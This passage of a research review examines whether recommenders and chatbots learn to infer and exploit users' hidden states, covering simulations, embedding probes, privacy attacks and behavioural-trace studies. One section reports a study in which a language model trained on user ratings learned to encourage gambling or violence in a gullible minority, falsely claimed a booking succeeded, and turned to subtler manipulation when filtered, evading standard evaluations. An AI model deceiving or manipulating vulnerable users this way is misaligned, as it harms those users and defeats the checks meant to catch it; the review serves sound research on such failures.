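| Recommender | What it earned reward for | Click rate | Readers who left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
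| Random choice | (no training) | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | (no training) | 61% | 20% |
| Deep Q-network | any click | 60% | 15% |
| Deep Q-network | clicks on far-left and far-right posts | 59% | 18% |
| Deep Q-network | clicks on lean-left, centre and lean-right posts | 51% | 23% |

When rewarded for any click, the network inferred each reader's leaning and then showed matching posts. Readers' beliefs shifted little on average, but they formed clusters, and no far-right readers remained. This result doesn't show that neural networks overlook manipulative strategies, because manipulation could have increased this one's reward very little. The probability of a click depends on how far the post is from the reader's views, and its maximum is the same for moderates and extremists. Polarised readers therefore click no more than anyone else when shown suitable posts. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's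 simulation, polarised readers did click more, so the recommender gained by polarising readers.

Rewarding only clicks on extreme posts produced a very different policy, which moved most readers to a belief of about −0.8 or 0.8. It usually showed lean-left and lean-right readers posts that matched their views first, and more extreme posts later. This order makes sense in the simulation, because early clicks build the trust that later posts need to have an effect. Centrists were the hardest to move, and nearly half of them left. The policy took longer to train than the one rewarded for every click.

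So a deep Q-network can learn to steer beliefs it never observes if its designers reward the outcome. Sparr's main concern is that someone might do this deliberately. The network's inference task was fairly easy, though. Trust depends on how often the reader has clicked, which the network could mostly count from its inputs, and the categories a reader clicks on reveal their belief quite directly. All readers also respond to posts according to the same equation, so the network didn't have to learn that some people move towards a post that would push others away.

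### Opinion estimates that start with a survey

A recommender can also estimate opinions explicitly. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a controller that does this in order to keep users clicking while discouraging extreme opinions. They tested it on 15 simulated users who influence one another. Each user has an opinion x between −1 and 1 and sees posts with a position p on the same scale. Eight users click with probability (1 + xp)/2, the rule from Rossi and colleagues' simulation. The other seven click with probability

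½ + ½e^(−4(x − p)²),

so they prefer posts close to their own opinion.

The controller shows each user one fixed position for 60 steps and records the click rate. A small neural network for each user then estimates the user's opinion from that user's click rate and the positions shown to all 15 users. For users of the first type, 60 responses determine the opinion x with a standard error of up to about 0.13/|p|, where p is the post's position. The estimate is reasonably accurate for extreme posts but nearly useless for neutral ones. For users of the second type, the click rate shows how far the opinion is from the post but not in which direction. Someone who clicks on 76% of neutral posts could have an opinion of 0.4 or −0.4.

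To train the networks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed to know the users' true opinions. They ran 500 trials, using 375 for training and 125 for testing. In each trial, they showed every user a fixed position for 100 steps and then asked them to rate their opinion. Each user therefore receives 50,000 recommendations before the controller starts work, which would take more than six years at the VK average of 22 items a day.

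The resulting estimates were close to the true opinions, but this accuracy may not come entirely from the clicks. In this simulation, the opinions users eventually settle on depend only on the positions they see, because all outside influences stay constant. The networks received every position as an input, so they could in principle have learned to predict opinions without using the clicks.

The controller also estimates how much each user's opinion responds to changes in the positions, which is very close to susceptibility. To do this, it makes small random changes to the positions during the first fifth of the run and uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy measurements. Because users influence each other, it has to estimate the effect of every user's posts on every user's opinion, which takes 225 numbers for 15 users and a trillion for a million users.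 The full controller achieved about 1.3% more engagement and 9.3% less polarisation than a version that ignored social ties.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave equal weight to engagement and to avoiding extreme opinions. If an operator set the second weight to zero, the system would use the same estimates to maximise clicks, including by changing users' opinions.

### Vulnerability in the user model

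Exploitation doesn't always need a neural network or an estimate of the user's state. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, put the complexity into the simulated user and kept the recommender simple. The user chooses actions by combining a habit system, which repeats what has been rewarding, with a planning system that considers consequences:

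Q = βQ_planning + (1 − β)Q_habit.

Here β is the weight on planning, and a low value represents an impulsive person. Brief use of social media has a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use, which has bad after-effects. The user can also choose healthy activities that are better in the long run.

The recommender is a bandit with four items. It gains 1 when the user accepts an item and loses 1 when the user refuses. For each item, it keeps a running average of these rewards that gives more weight to recent ones. It has no representation of impulsivity or health. Livella and colleagues simulated 200 users for 100,000 steps in each of many settings. When most of the content was highly addictive, most users ended up in a pattern that the researchers classify as addicted, choosing short-term rewards too often. When most of it was not addictive, users gradually left the platform for healthier activities.

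This outcome depends mainly on the content and on how the simulated users learn. The recommender only has to learn which items users accept. Livella and colleagues also tested a recommender with a second module that earns reward when users avoid content and loses reward when they stay too long. This recommender reduced addiction, but many users eventually stopped using the service. More users alternated between social media and healthy activities when the first module learned more slowly and both modules learned from every interaction.

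Other researchers are building user simulators with more detailed psychology. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, combine a language model with three hidden states, which they call cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence. Each is a number between 0 and 1. After every item, emotional satisfaction e moves towards a target e* that depends on the item:

e′ = e + 0.35(e* − e).

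If the target stayed the same, five items would move the mood 88% of the way to it, so a mood in this simulator can change almost completely within minutes. The other two states use the same rate of 0.35. Zhang and colleagues chose a single rate to keep the model compact, not because they believe all three states change equally fast in people.

The real logs that the simulator imitates don't record these states. Zhang and colleagues reconstruct them by feeding logged clicks through their own equations, then check whether simulated users go through similar states. They say that this measures consistency within the model and does not validate the states against real psychology. The simulator could still be useful for predicting clicks. But if a recommender learned to exploit low emotional satisfaction in simulated users, it would be exploiting a pattern in the equations that real users may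 not share.

### Language models and the vulnerable 2%

The clearest case of a network learning to single out a vulnerable minority comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training, to get good ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers updated the chatbot using the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

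In one setting, users ask a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, smoking or violent impulses. Most rate sensible advice highly, but some are "gameable", meaning they give better ratings if the chatbot encourages the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

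The chatbot could tell the groups apart from a profile it read before each conversation, which gave the user's age, job, history and character traits. Williams and colleagues had another language model write these profiles, with instructions to suggest that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. One profile describes a gameable user who tends to follow suggestions without questioning them. A language model has learned from its original training data what such a description implies, so it doesn't need to learn the concept of gullibility from ratings.

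The effect persisted when Williams and colleagues did not tell the chatbot that gameable users were gullible, so the cue doesn't have to be an explicit label. But some difference in the inputs must have remained for the chatbot to treat the groups differently.

Finding susceptible users from the text of their profiles is much easier than finding them from their clicks. When 2% of users have a trait, evidence has to be 49 times as likely for people with the trait as for others to bring the odds to even. In the earlier worked example, a click-based recommender needed about 138 provocative items to get that much evidence. A single phrase is enough if it is 49 times as common in gameable users' profiles as in other profiles. Recommenders sometimes have text to use. YouTube's user model, for example, takes in a person's latest search queries, though few people would describe themselves as easily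 led in a search query.

The training method may also have given the minority more influence than its size suggests. The method keeps only the top 6.25% of conversations as good examples, so if gameable users produced the highest ratings, they could supply as many as a third of those examples while making up 2% of conversations. A network that minimises average prediction error over all users would not amplify a rare group this way.

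Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to detect and remove. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In another setting, a chatbot learned to say it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

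The successful training covered conversations of only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was so unstable that harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their optimisation method and expect better methods to make longer-term manipulation more effective. Until someone shows this, their results are evidence that a model can learn to exploit a vulnerability visible at the start of a conversation, but little evidence that it can learn to change a person gradually.

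All the users were simulated, so the experiments don't show whether, or how often, real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, which is plausible given the result at 2%. But they don't show that a real chatbot could recognise such a minority from the information it has about its users.

### How the predictions hold up

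As predicted, Sparr's network could shift the beliefs of readers it had not trained on. But these readers came from the same distribution as the training readers and reacted according to the same equations. He did not test the harder case of people who start with the same views but react in the opposite way.

The theory also predicted that learners able to experiment on users would find more delayed exploits than learners restricted to logs. Carroll and colleagues' planners fit this prediction in terms of engagement. The planner with worse information did more damage, which the theory did not predict. A single simulation can't show how common this is, but the result means that a platform's inability to model its users accurately does not reliably protect them.

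The prediction for rare traits was that a network would often fail to separate susceptible users from the rest. The 2% result is not a counterexample, because the prediction concerned traits that barely affect ordinary clicks, and the chatbot received a written description. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to hide a small susceptible group among ordinary users and give the network only clicks. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Sparr included such a group.

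Small action advantages are probably the most serious obstacle for real recommenders, and these simulations hardly test it. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, planning gained 1.78 units of engagement per session. The reported standard errors imply that session totals have a standard deviation of at most about 3.2, so around 25 sessions with each policy would be enough to detect the gain at two standard errors. If the gain were a hundred times smaller, detecting it would take around 250,000 sessions with each policy, and a learner would first have to find the better policy. Sparr suggests making clicks less frequent and belief shifts smaller until manipulation is no longer feasible. Running that experiment with a tabular learner and a neural network on the same simulated users would show how small an effect each can still exploit.

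## What learned user embeddings contain

Researchers can look up the hidden state of a simulated user, but with real people they have to look for signs of it in the user embedding. Embeddings are hard to interpret. None of the 1,152 numbers in YouTube's embedding has an assigned meaning, and a taste for football may be spread across many of them.

A probe can find only attributes that researchers already know for some users. Without that information, they can split the embeddings into simpler parts and try to work out what each part means.

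### An embedding as a sum of habits

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, split embeddings into "behavioural modes". A mode is a recognisable pattern of consumption, such as that of a dog owner or a new parent, and they assume that each person follows only a few. If mode k produces action z with probability pₖ(z), a person's actions come from the mixture

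p(z) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(z),

where the weights wₖ add up to 1 and most of them are zero. Suppose the embedding u is the average of one vector per action. Then it is approximately

u ≈ Σₖ wₖ dₖ,

where dₖ is the average vector for actions typical of mode k. Someone whose purchases are 70% dog owner and 30% new parent has an embedding near 0.7 d_dog + 0.3 d_parent. A transformer's embedding is not a plain average of this kind, but Kozaczuk and colleagues argue that it has roughly the same structure.

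To recover the weights, they have to find the directions dₖ without knowing them in advance. There may be more modes than numbers in the embedding, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Kozaczuk and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc u + b), û = W_dec a.

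ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

L = ‖u − û‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features. If this works, each column j of W_dec points along one mode, and aⱼ measures how strongly the person follows that mode.

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 synthetic shoppers whose modes they knew. Each shopper had two to six of 75 modes, and a language model wrote a matching purchase history in which 5–20% of the orders were unrelated to the shopper's modes. They then trained SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item, on these histories, and averaged its final layer over each history to get embeddings of 256 numbers. They counted a mode as recovered if one of the autoencoder's directions lay within about 45 degrees of the mode's true direction, which random directions in 256 dimensions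 almost never do. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 modes. Principal component analysis, a standard method whose components are always perpendicular, recovered none.

Measuring how much of each mode a shopper has was harder. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights averaged 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. Even a linear readout fitted to the true weights reached only 0.78. When the transformer had 64 numbers to represent 75 modes, the autoencoder recovered 71% of the modes and the similarity fell to 0.41.

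Other researchers found that sparse autoencoders with nearly random directions can do as well as trained ones on language models, which suggests that the features may be less meaningful than they look. Kozaczuk and colleagues tested such a baseline on the synthetic shoppers, where it did about as well as trained autoencoders only when the embeddings were very short. They did not test it on real data.

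### What the method found in real data

One of the real datasets contains 1.8 million Amazon purchases by about 5,000 Americans, who also answered a survey about life events. Kozaczuk and colleagues counted each person's purchases by category in six-month windows and compressed the counts to 128 numbers with a linear method rather than a neural network. The other contains film ratings, which they turned into embeddings with SASRec and a similar transformer, BERT4Rec.

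For each feature, a language model looked at ten people with high values and ten without, then named the feature. To find a group such as new parents, another model picked the features whose names fitted that description, and the system ranked everyone by those features. Lift is the share of new parents among the people at the top of the ranking, divided by their share of the population.

| Embedding | What the system looked for | AUROC | Lift |
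| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed purchase counts | New parents and people who had moved | 0.715 | 5.3 |
| Compressed purchase counts | Later buyers in six product categories | 0.705 | 1.9 |
| SASRec, films | Audiences such as Tarantino fans | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| BERT4Rec, films | The same audiences | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| SASRec, films | Age, gender and occupation groups | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| BERT4Rec, films | The same groups | 0.60 | 2.1 |

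The life-event figures are averages over two very different tasks, identifying movers and identifying new parents. Movers made up 21.5% of the sample, so even a perfect ranking of them could have achieved a lift of only about 4.7. For the average to be 5.3, the lift for new parents must have been at least 6. New parents made up 5.2% of the sample, so at least 30% of the people at the top of that list were new parents.

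The system performed well for one that had no labelled examples. But it used purchases from the year of the event onwards, so the parents it detected had probably already started buying baby products. Kozaczuk and colleagues left out other events in the survey, such as divorce and changing jobs, because there were too few cases or because the event did not show up in the categories people bought from. The result therefore applies to life events that noticeably change what people buy, and divorce would be harder to infer.

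The autoencoder itself contributed little to the AUROC, since an older method, independent component analysis, scored 0.713 on the same life events. The transformers were much more sophisticated than the purchase counts, but their AUROCs for age, gender and occupation, which the films reveal only indirectly, are not far above guessing.

None of these tasks involved a mood, a belief or susceptibility. The model behind the method also cannot represent passing moods, because it assumes that a person's weights stay fixed and that each action is an independent draw. The synthetic histories were in random order. Kozaczuk and colleagues note that they studied snapshots, not changes over time. In *POLAR*, Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) did find that users' vectors drifted rightward as they kept posting on an extremist forum, but they learned the vectors from what people wrote, which reveals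 opinions far more directly than clicks do.

Some features of the film embeddings tracked how much a person watched, regardless of which films they chose. These features are the closest thing in the study to a sign of compulsive use, though people watch a lot of films for many other reasons.

### Private attributes and attempts to remove them

An outsider may be able to infer a user's personal attributes without the user's embedding. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) infer attributes such as gender, age or occupation from the items a system recommends to someone. In one scenario, an insider combines the learned vectors of the recommended items and feeds the result to a classifier. In another, an outsider picks the public recommendation model whose lists best match the real ones, adds similar items to the target's list, and runs a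 classifier on the longer list.

Zhang and Liu report accuracies of 0.764 and 0.648. These are hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer is, because if 70% of users are men, guessing "man" every time has an accuracy of 0.70. Still, if someone can infer an attribute from the recommendations, what the system recommends must vary with that attribute. This is stronger evidence that the system uses the attribute than a successful probe of the embedding would be. But it doesn't show that the system responds to age itself, since older users may get more westerns because they watch more of them.

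For the same reason, it is hard to remove an attribute from an embedding. Suppose 70% of older users and 40% of younger ones like westerns, and the two groups are equally large. Someone who knows only whether a user likes westerns can guess the user's age group with 65% accuracy. With ten tastes that differ this much between the groups and are unrelated to each other within each group, the accuracy is 84%. Engineers can delete the direction that best predicts age, but as long as the embedding keeps the ten tastes, another classifier can still use them to predict age.

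In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) measured a similar trade-off for items. Many recommenders use a language model to turn a film's description into a vector, and companies sometimes share these vectors because nobody can read them. Beková and Alves tried to identify the film behind each vector by comparing it with vectors they made from other descriptions of the same films. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes first and about 0.5 if it typically comes second. When both sets of vectors came from plot descriptions, the score was between 0.61 and 0.82, depending on the language model and the number of candidate films.

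One defence is to rewrite the descriptions without titles, actors' names or other identifying details. After this change, an attacker who had only titles scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but one with independent plot descriptions still scored between 0.32 and 0.51. Guessing among 1,000 films would score less than 0.01. The rewritten descriptions also made predicted ratings less accurate. A film's plot both identifies it and helps to predict who will like it, so removing every clue would leave the recommender little to use.

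Beková and Alves cite earlier work in which user embeddings leaked private attributes, and newer methods that train recommenders to remove those attributes from the embeddings. Kozaczuk and colleagues suggest that named features would make it easier to find and delete sensitive directions, but they did not test how much sensitive information a new probe could recover after the deletion.

### Networks that encode a state estimate

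A recommender could in principle encode more than a list of habits. For example, it could encode the probabilities that a Bayes filter would assign to the hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that transformers trained only to predict the next symbol learn to encode such probabilities.

They generated sequences of symbols from hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces a symbol at each step. One process had three hidden states and three symbols. Because they knew the process, they could calculate the exact state estimate b after every sequence. They then recorded the transformer's 64 internal numbers, a, and fitted a linear map

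b ≈ Wa + c.

For this process, the possible state estimates form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The fitted map reproduced the fractal from the transformer's final layer. A map fitted to 20% of the sequences also reproduced it when tested on the rest. Shuffling the estimates among sequences made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting. The match improved gradually during training.

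Another process repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the network needs the first bit to predict the third. Shai and colleagues could not find the full state estimate in any single layer of a transformer trained on this process, including the final one, but they found it when they combined all the layers. Distances between the encoded estimates closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), and matched differences in the next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

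Many user embeddings come from a recommender's final layer, so a probe of the embedding can miss information that earlier layers contain. Suppose two types of user behave identically today but will react differently to a run of alarming clips next week. A model trained to predict the next item may drop this difference before the final layer, even if its earlier layers contain it.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer computes the estimate. Attention processes all the symbols at once, whereas a Bayes filter processes them in order. In the three-state process, attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds a separate correction for each past symbol. Each step further into the past multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability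 of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15, the correction for a symbol from five steps ago is about 5% of its original size.

Bayesian updating multiplies odds, so adding up corrections gives a different result. In the earlier example, 2% of users are susceptible and each click on a provocative item multiplies the odds by 1.5. One click raises the probability by about one percentage point. Adding ten such corrections gives 12%, but the correct probability after ten clicks in a row is 54%. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a later layer in their networks turned the sum into nearly the exact estimate, but they tested only small transformers on this one family of processes.

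### Would a recommender do the same?

Like these transformers, recommenders are trained to predict what comes next in a sequence, in their case a user's history. Shai and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many users has to infer both the kind of user and that user's current state. They did not test this, and their data came from processes with three to five hidden states and fixed rules.

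The experiment with synthetic shoppers comes closest to a test on a recommender. A linear readout recovered much of each shopper's mix of modes from the transformer's embedding. This supports the idea for lasting types but provides no evidence about changing states, because the shoppers had none.

Noise in the data limits what the network can encode. In the example with susceptible users, even if a network computed the exact state estimate after 32 provocative items, a probe using it to identify those users would have an AUROC of only about 0.82, because the clicks are ambiguous. Shai and colleagues could compare the network with the exact estimate, but with real users, researchers know at most the trait itself, from a questionnaire. If a probe then has an AUROC of 0.6, the embedding may have lost the information, or the history may never have contained it. Training a strong classifier on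 the raw log with the same labels would help distinguish these cases.

Real users and catalogues also change, so engineers must retrain the network to keep it accurate. After retraining, a given direction in the embedding space may represent something else. A probe that worked in March may therefore fail in June, even if users' moods are as visible in their behaviour as before.

A viewing history depends on both the viewer and the recommender's policy for choosing videos, whereas the symbols in Shai and colleagues' experiments came only from the hidden process. If the policy chose videos using only the history that the network also receives, its choices add no evidence about the user's state, and the network can still compute the right estimate. But if the policy also used a search for "can't sleep" that the network doesn't receive, its choices carry information about that search. The network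 can learn to infer sleeplessness from those choices, but this inference will stop working when the policy changes.

Encoding susceptibility itself does little to improve the predictions of a model trained on ordinary viewing, so a probe would mostly detect susceptibility through its correlation with ordinary tastes.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by simulating users with known moods and lasting traits, letting a recommender choose their items, and training SASRec on the resulting log. They could then fit a linear map from SASRec's internal activations to the exact state estimate, and check whether the same map still works after they change the recommender that chooses the items. The result might differ for networks trained on long-term reward, like those of Lambrechts and Bolland.

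### What size, averaging and updates throw away

A state estimate over k states takes k − 1 numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1. Shai and colleagues infer that a network needs about as many internal dimensions as the process has states to predict as well as possible. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, which would just fit into YouTube's 1,152 numbers, but eleven traits have 2,048, which would not. The network also needs most of that space for the user's tastes. It can save space by storing one probability per trait, but then it loses links between traits, such as that someone is either lonely or bored and probably not both. Shai and colleagues expect networks in realistic domains to compress the estimate, but nobody knows which distinctions this compression preserves.

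Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, measured how compressing user embeddings affects ranking. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into a film recommender with embeddings of 1,024 numbers. With 32 active features per user, the system kept 95% of its original recall, the share of a user's held-out films that it placed in the top 20. Most of the information this recommender needs to rank films for a person therefore fits into a few dozen active features. The autoencoder could still discard information about a rare vulnerability with little effect on recall.

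Averaging over a long history especially weakens the signal of passing moods. If a mood shifts the vectors of 20 items in a history of 2,000, the average moves by only 1% of that shift, and the other items still add random variation. The signal-to-noise ratio is ten times lower than in an average over just those 20 items. A transformer can reduce this loss by encoding the mood at many positions before the averaging, but only if training rewards this.

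Updates may also come too late to capture a mood. Suppose a user switches between two moods with probability 0.05 after each item, so a mood lasts 20 items on average. Confidence in an estimate of the mood should then fall toward 50%, with the excess over 50% shrinking by a factor of 0.9 per item, the same kind of decay that Piotrowski and colleagues found in attention. If the system's estimate of the user's mood is 95% certain when it computes the embedding, that certainty should drop to 54% after 22 items, about a day's viewing for the average VK user. With daily updates like YouTube's, a system could exploit such a mood only through its list of recent actions. An estimate of a trait that lasts for years would lose almost no accuracy overnight.

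### Decodable information and used information

Changing an embedding and observing the effect on recommendations is a better test of whether the recommender uses the information in it than reading the embedding. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, using transformers trained on users' film and music histories. With an autoencoder, they found features for categories including horror films, Japanese animation and the Star Wars series, although the transformer had received only item IDs. The feature that best matched each genre had an average correlation of 0.44 with it, compared with 0.20 for the best single neuron in the original network.

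The researchers then changed the value of one feature for every user. As they raised the science-fiction feature, the share of science fiction in the top ten recommendations rose steadily, and large negative values removed nearly all of it. So the network uses this feature to choose films. Even when every film recommended to one user was science fiction, many were also action or thriller films, that user's favourite genres. Changes of less than 2 units mostly reduced ranking accuracy by less than 10%.

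Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe for each genre. The probes correlated with the genres much more strongly than the autoencoder's features did, at 0.7 on average, but pushing the embedding along a probe's direction changed the recommendations by about as much as using the autoencoder's feature. So the network doesn't necessarily depend more on a direction that matches a genre more closely.

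Spišák and colleagues found a clearer mismatch when they tried the same approach on a linear recommender, ELSA, and a neural network, MultVAE. By some measures, MultVAE's features matched film tags more selectively than ELSA's. But when the researchers boosted the feature that best represented a tag, ELSA recommended more films with that tag and MultVAE did not, because many tags shared the same feature in MultVAE. Picking the feature most specific to each tag helped somewhat.

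None of these experiments changed a feature for a mood or a vulnerability. For a simple ranker, the test would be easy to calculate. Let v be a direction of length 1 that predicts anxiety, and let m be the average of h·v over all users. Replacing h with

h′ = h + (m − h·v)v

gives this user the average value in that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. The score of item i changes by (m − h·v)(v·eᵢ). If v·eᵢ is the same for every item, the ranking stays the same, and the system doesn't use the direction at all. Now suppose m is 0, the user's value is 0.5, and v·eᵢ is 0.4 for an alarming clip and −0.1 for a calm one. The edit then lowers the alarming clip by 0.25 relative to the calm one. If its lead was smaller than that, the order flips.

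Large rankers don't have a formula this simple, but engineers can feed them the edited embedding and compare the new recommendations with the original ones. Setting the value to its average is safer than pushing it to an extreme. For example, the highest setting that Klenitskiy and colleagues show for science fiction exceeds most values in real data, so it shows what the network can do more than what it normally does.

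A changed list could have several explanations. For example, anxious people may watch more news, in which case the edit also removes information about an ordinary taste for news. Researchers could narrow these down by training the probe within groups of users who watch the same topics at the same hours, and by checking that edits of the same size in random directions have less effect. An unchanged list would be weak evidence of safety, because the ranker may get the same information from other directions in the embedding or from the user's recent actions. Engineers would have to repeat the test with all of these inputs edited together.

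To find out whether the use is harmful, a platform would have to run a randomised experiment. It could measure consenting users' anxiety with a questionnaire, serve a random half of them from edited embeddings and the rest from the originals, and later compare watch time and wellbeing. If the edit reduced watch time among anxious users and left them better off, while other users hardly changed, that would be good evidence that the recommender had been exploiting anxiety. If anxious users watched less and felt worse, the system had probably been using the same information to help them.

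## What behavioural traces reveal about real people

Researchers typically ask volunteers to fill in a questionnaire about a mental state such as anxiety and to share their Likes, viewing history or betting account. They then train a model to predict the answers from the behaviour. Most of these models use raw logs instead of a recommender's embedding, so the results show how much information the data contain, not how much of it a deployed system encodes or uses. The most important results are for people the model was not trained on, because a flexible model can fit almost anyone in its training data.

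### Traits from Likes and music

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American Facebook users with an average of 170 Likes each. They compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers (30 for a few attributes with less data), in effect a simple user embedding, and used linear and logistic regression to predict personal attributes from them. They trained each model on nine tenths of the people and tested it on the rest, rotating until everyone had been in a test group.

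| Attribute | Source of the label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African American or white | Profile photo | AUROC 0.95 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | AUROC 0.85 |
| Smoking, drinking, drug use, relationship status | Survey or profile | AUROC 0.65–0.73 |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | Survey | AUROC 0.60 |
| Openness to experience | Questionnaire | r = 0.43 |
| Intelligence | Reasoning test | r = 0.39 |
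| Life satisfaction | Questionnaire | r = 0.17 |

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. If both follow a bell curve, the probability that the model correctly predicts whether someone is above or below average is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That is 64% for openness and 55% for life satisfaction. When people took the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes predict a person's score almost as well as an earlier attempt at the same test. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that life satisfaction may be harder to predict because people's answers vary with their mood, while Likes build up over a longer period.

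A single Like rarely revealed a user's traits. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay, for example, had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on Likes of popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that each provided a little evidence.

Later research on personality has produced similar figures. A meta-analysis of Facebook studies, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, found an average correlation of 0.34, which is enough to guess correctly 61% of the time whether someone scores in the upper or lower half on a trait. Another meta-analysis, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found average correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Musical Preferences Predict Personality* found that likes for musical artists alone also predicted personality among 21,929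 people.

Listening logs can be much less informative. *Deep Beats, Deep Thoughts?* (Sust, Bergmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the intelligence scores of 185 people in Germany could be predicted from five months of music listening on their phones. For people left out of training, the best model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.10 with actual scores, and its errors were about as large as those from guessing the average score for everyone. The weak signal may partly reflect age, because older participants tended to score lower. The logs also don't distinguish songs people chose from songs a playlist or algorithm chose for them. This problem should be worse for a video feed that picks nearly everything its users see.

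### Compulsive use, depression and anxiety

For a short-video app like Mira's, the most relevant evidence comes from TikTok. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,590 users six questions adapted from a Facebook addiction scale. Users were classed as "highly likely addicted" if they scored at least 3 out of 5 on four or more questions, or if they agreed that they were addicted, and 27% met this definition. Yang and colleagues then paid participants to request their data from TikTok and donate it, and obtained 107 usable viewing histories.

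The donors who were highly likely to be addicted watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes in the least addicted group. They also came back to the app every four or five hours, compared with every nine hours. But their sessions were not significantly longer, and both groups finished, liked and shared similar proportions of the videos they saw.

Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network on viewing time, videos per session, the gaps between sessions and the number of positive videos watched. On people left out of training, it identified 18 of the 39 donors rated highly likely to be addicted and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 68. These figures may be slightly too good, because the researchers chose three of the four features after seeing that they differed between groups in the same 107 people. TikTok has much more detailed data and could probably do better.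 But addiction depends on harm, such as conflict with work or family, which may leave no trace in a viewing history. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* (Marengo, Montag and colleagues, 2022) predicted the self-reported addictive tendencies of 1,094 Facebook users with a correlation just above 0.30.

Zhang, Zaman and colleagues (2020) report much higher figures in *The Relationships of Deteriorating Depression and Anxiety With Longitudinal Behavioral Changes*. They collected the Google Search and YouTube histories of 49 American students and gave them depression and anxiety questionnaires in January and May 2020, before and during the first pandemic lockdown. Students whose activity at 3 a.m. increased more also tended to become more depressed (r = 0.75) and more anxious (r = 0.74). A linear model used changes in late-night activity and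 in how often students watched videos in quick succession to predict changes in depression. Its reported R² was 0.84, meaning it explained 84% of the variation.

This is probably far too optimistic. The researchers tested dozens of features on all 49 students and built their models from those that correlated with the questionnaire scores. They then left out one student at a time for testing, but every student had already influenced the choice of features. They also report R² averaged over these single-student tests. R² compares a model's errors with the variation among the people tested, and one person has no variation, so it is unclear what this average measures. Late-night use is still a plausible sign of trouble, and any platform can detect it.

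*Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) used larger samples and found much weaker relationships. People who visited web pages with more negative text during short browsing sessions reported more psychiatric symptoms, with correlations of 0.13 among 287 people and 0.14 among another 447. The second result replicates the first, but neither correlation measures how well a trained model would predict new people's symptoms. Other evidence from individuals' searches is scarce. *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*, a critical review, describes only a few such studies, including one with 108 students and another with 92 adults.

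### Gambling accounts

Online problem gambling is the closest example of a vulnerability that a company could exploit for money. The operator sees every bet, deposit and withdrawal, and it earns more when a customer keeps losing. Several European countries require operators to identify problem gamblers, so many operators need a detection system anyway.

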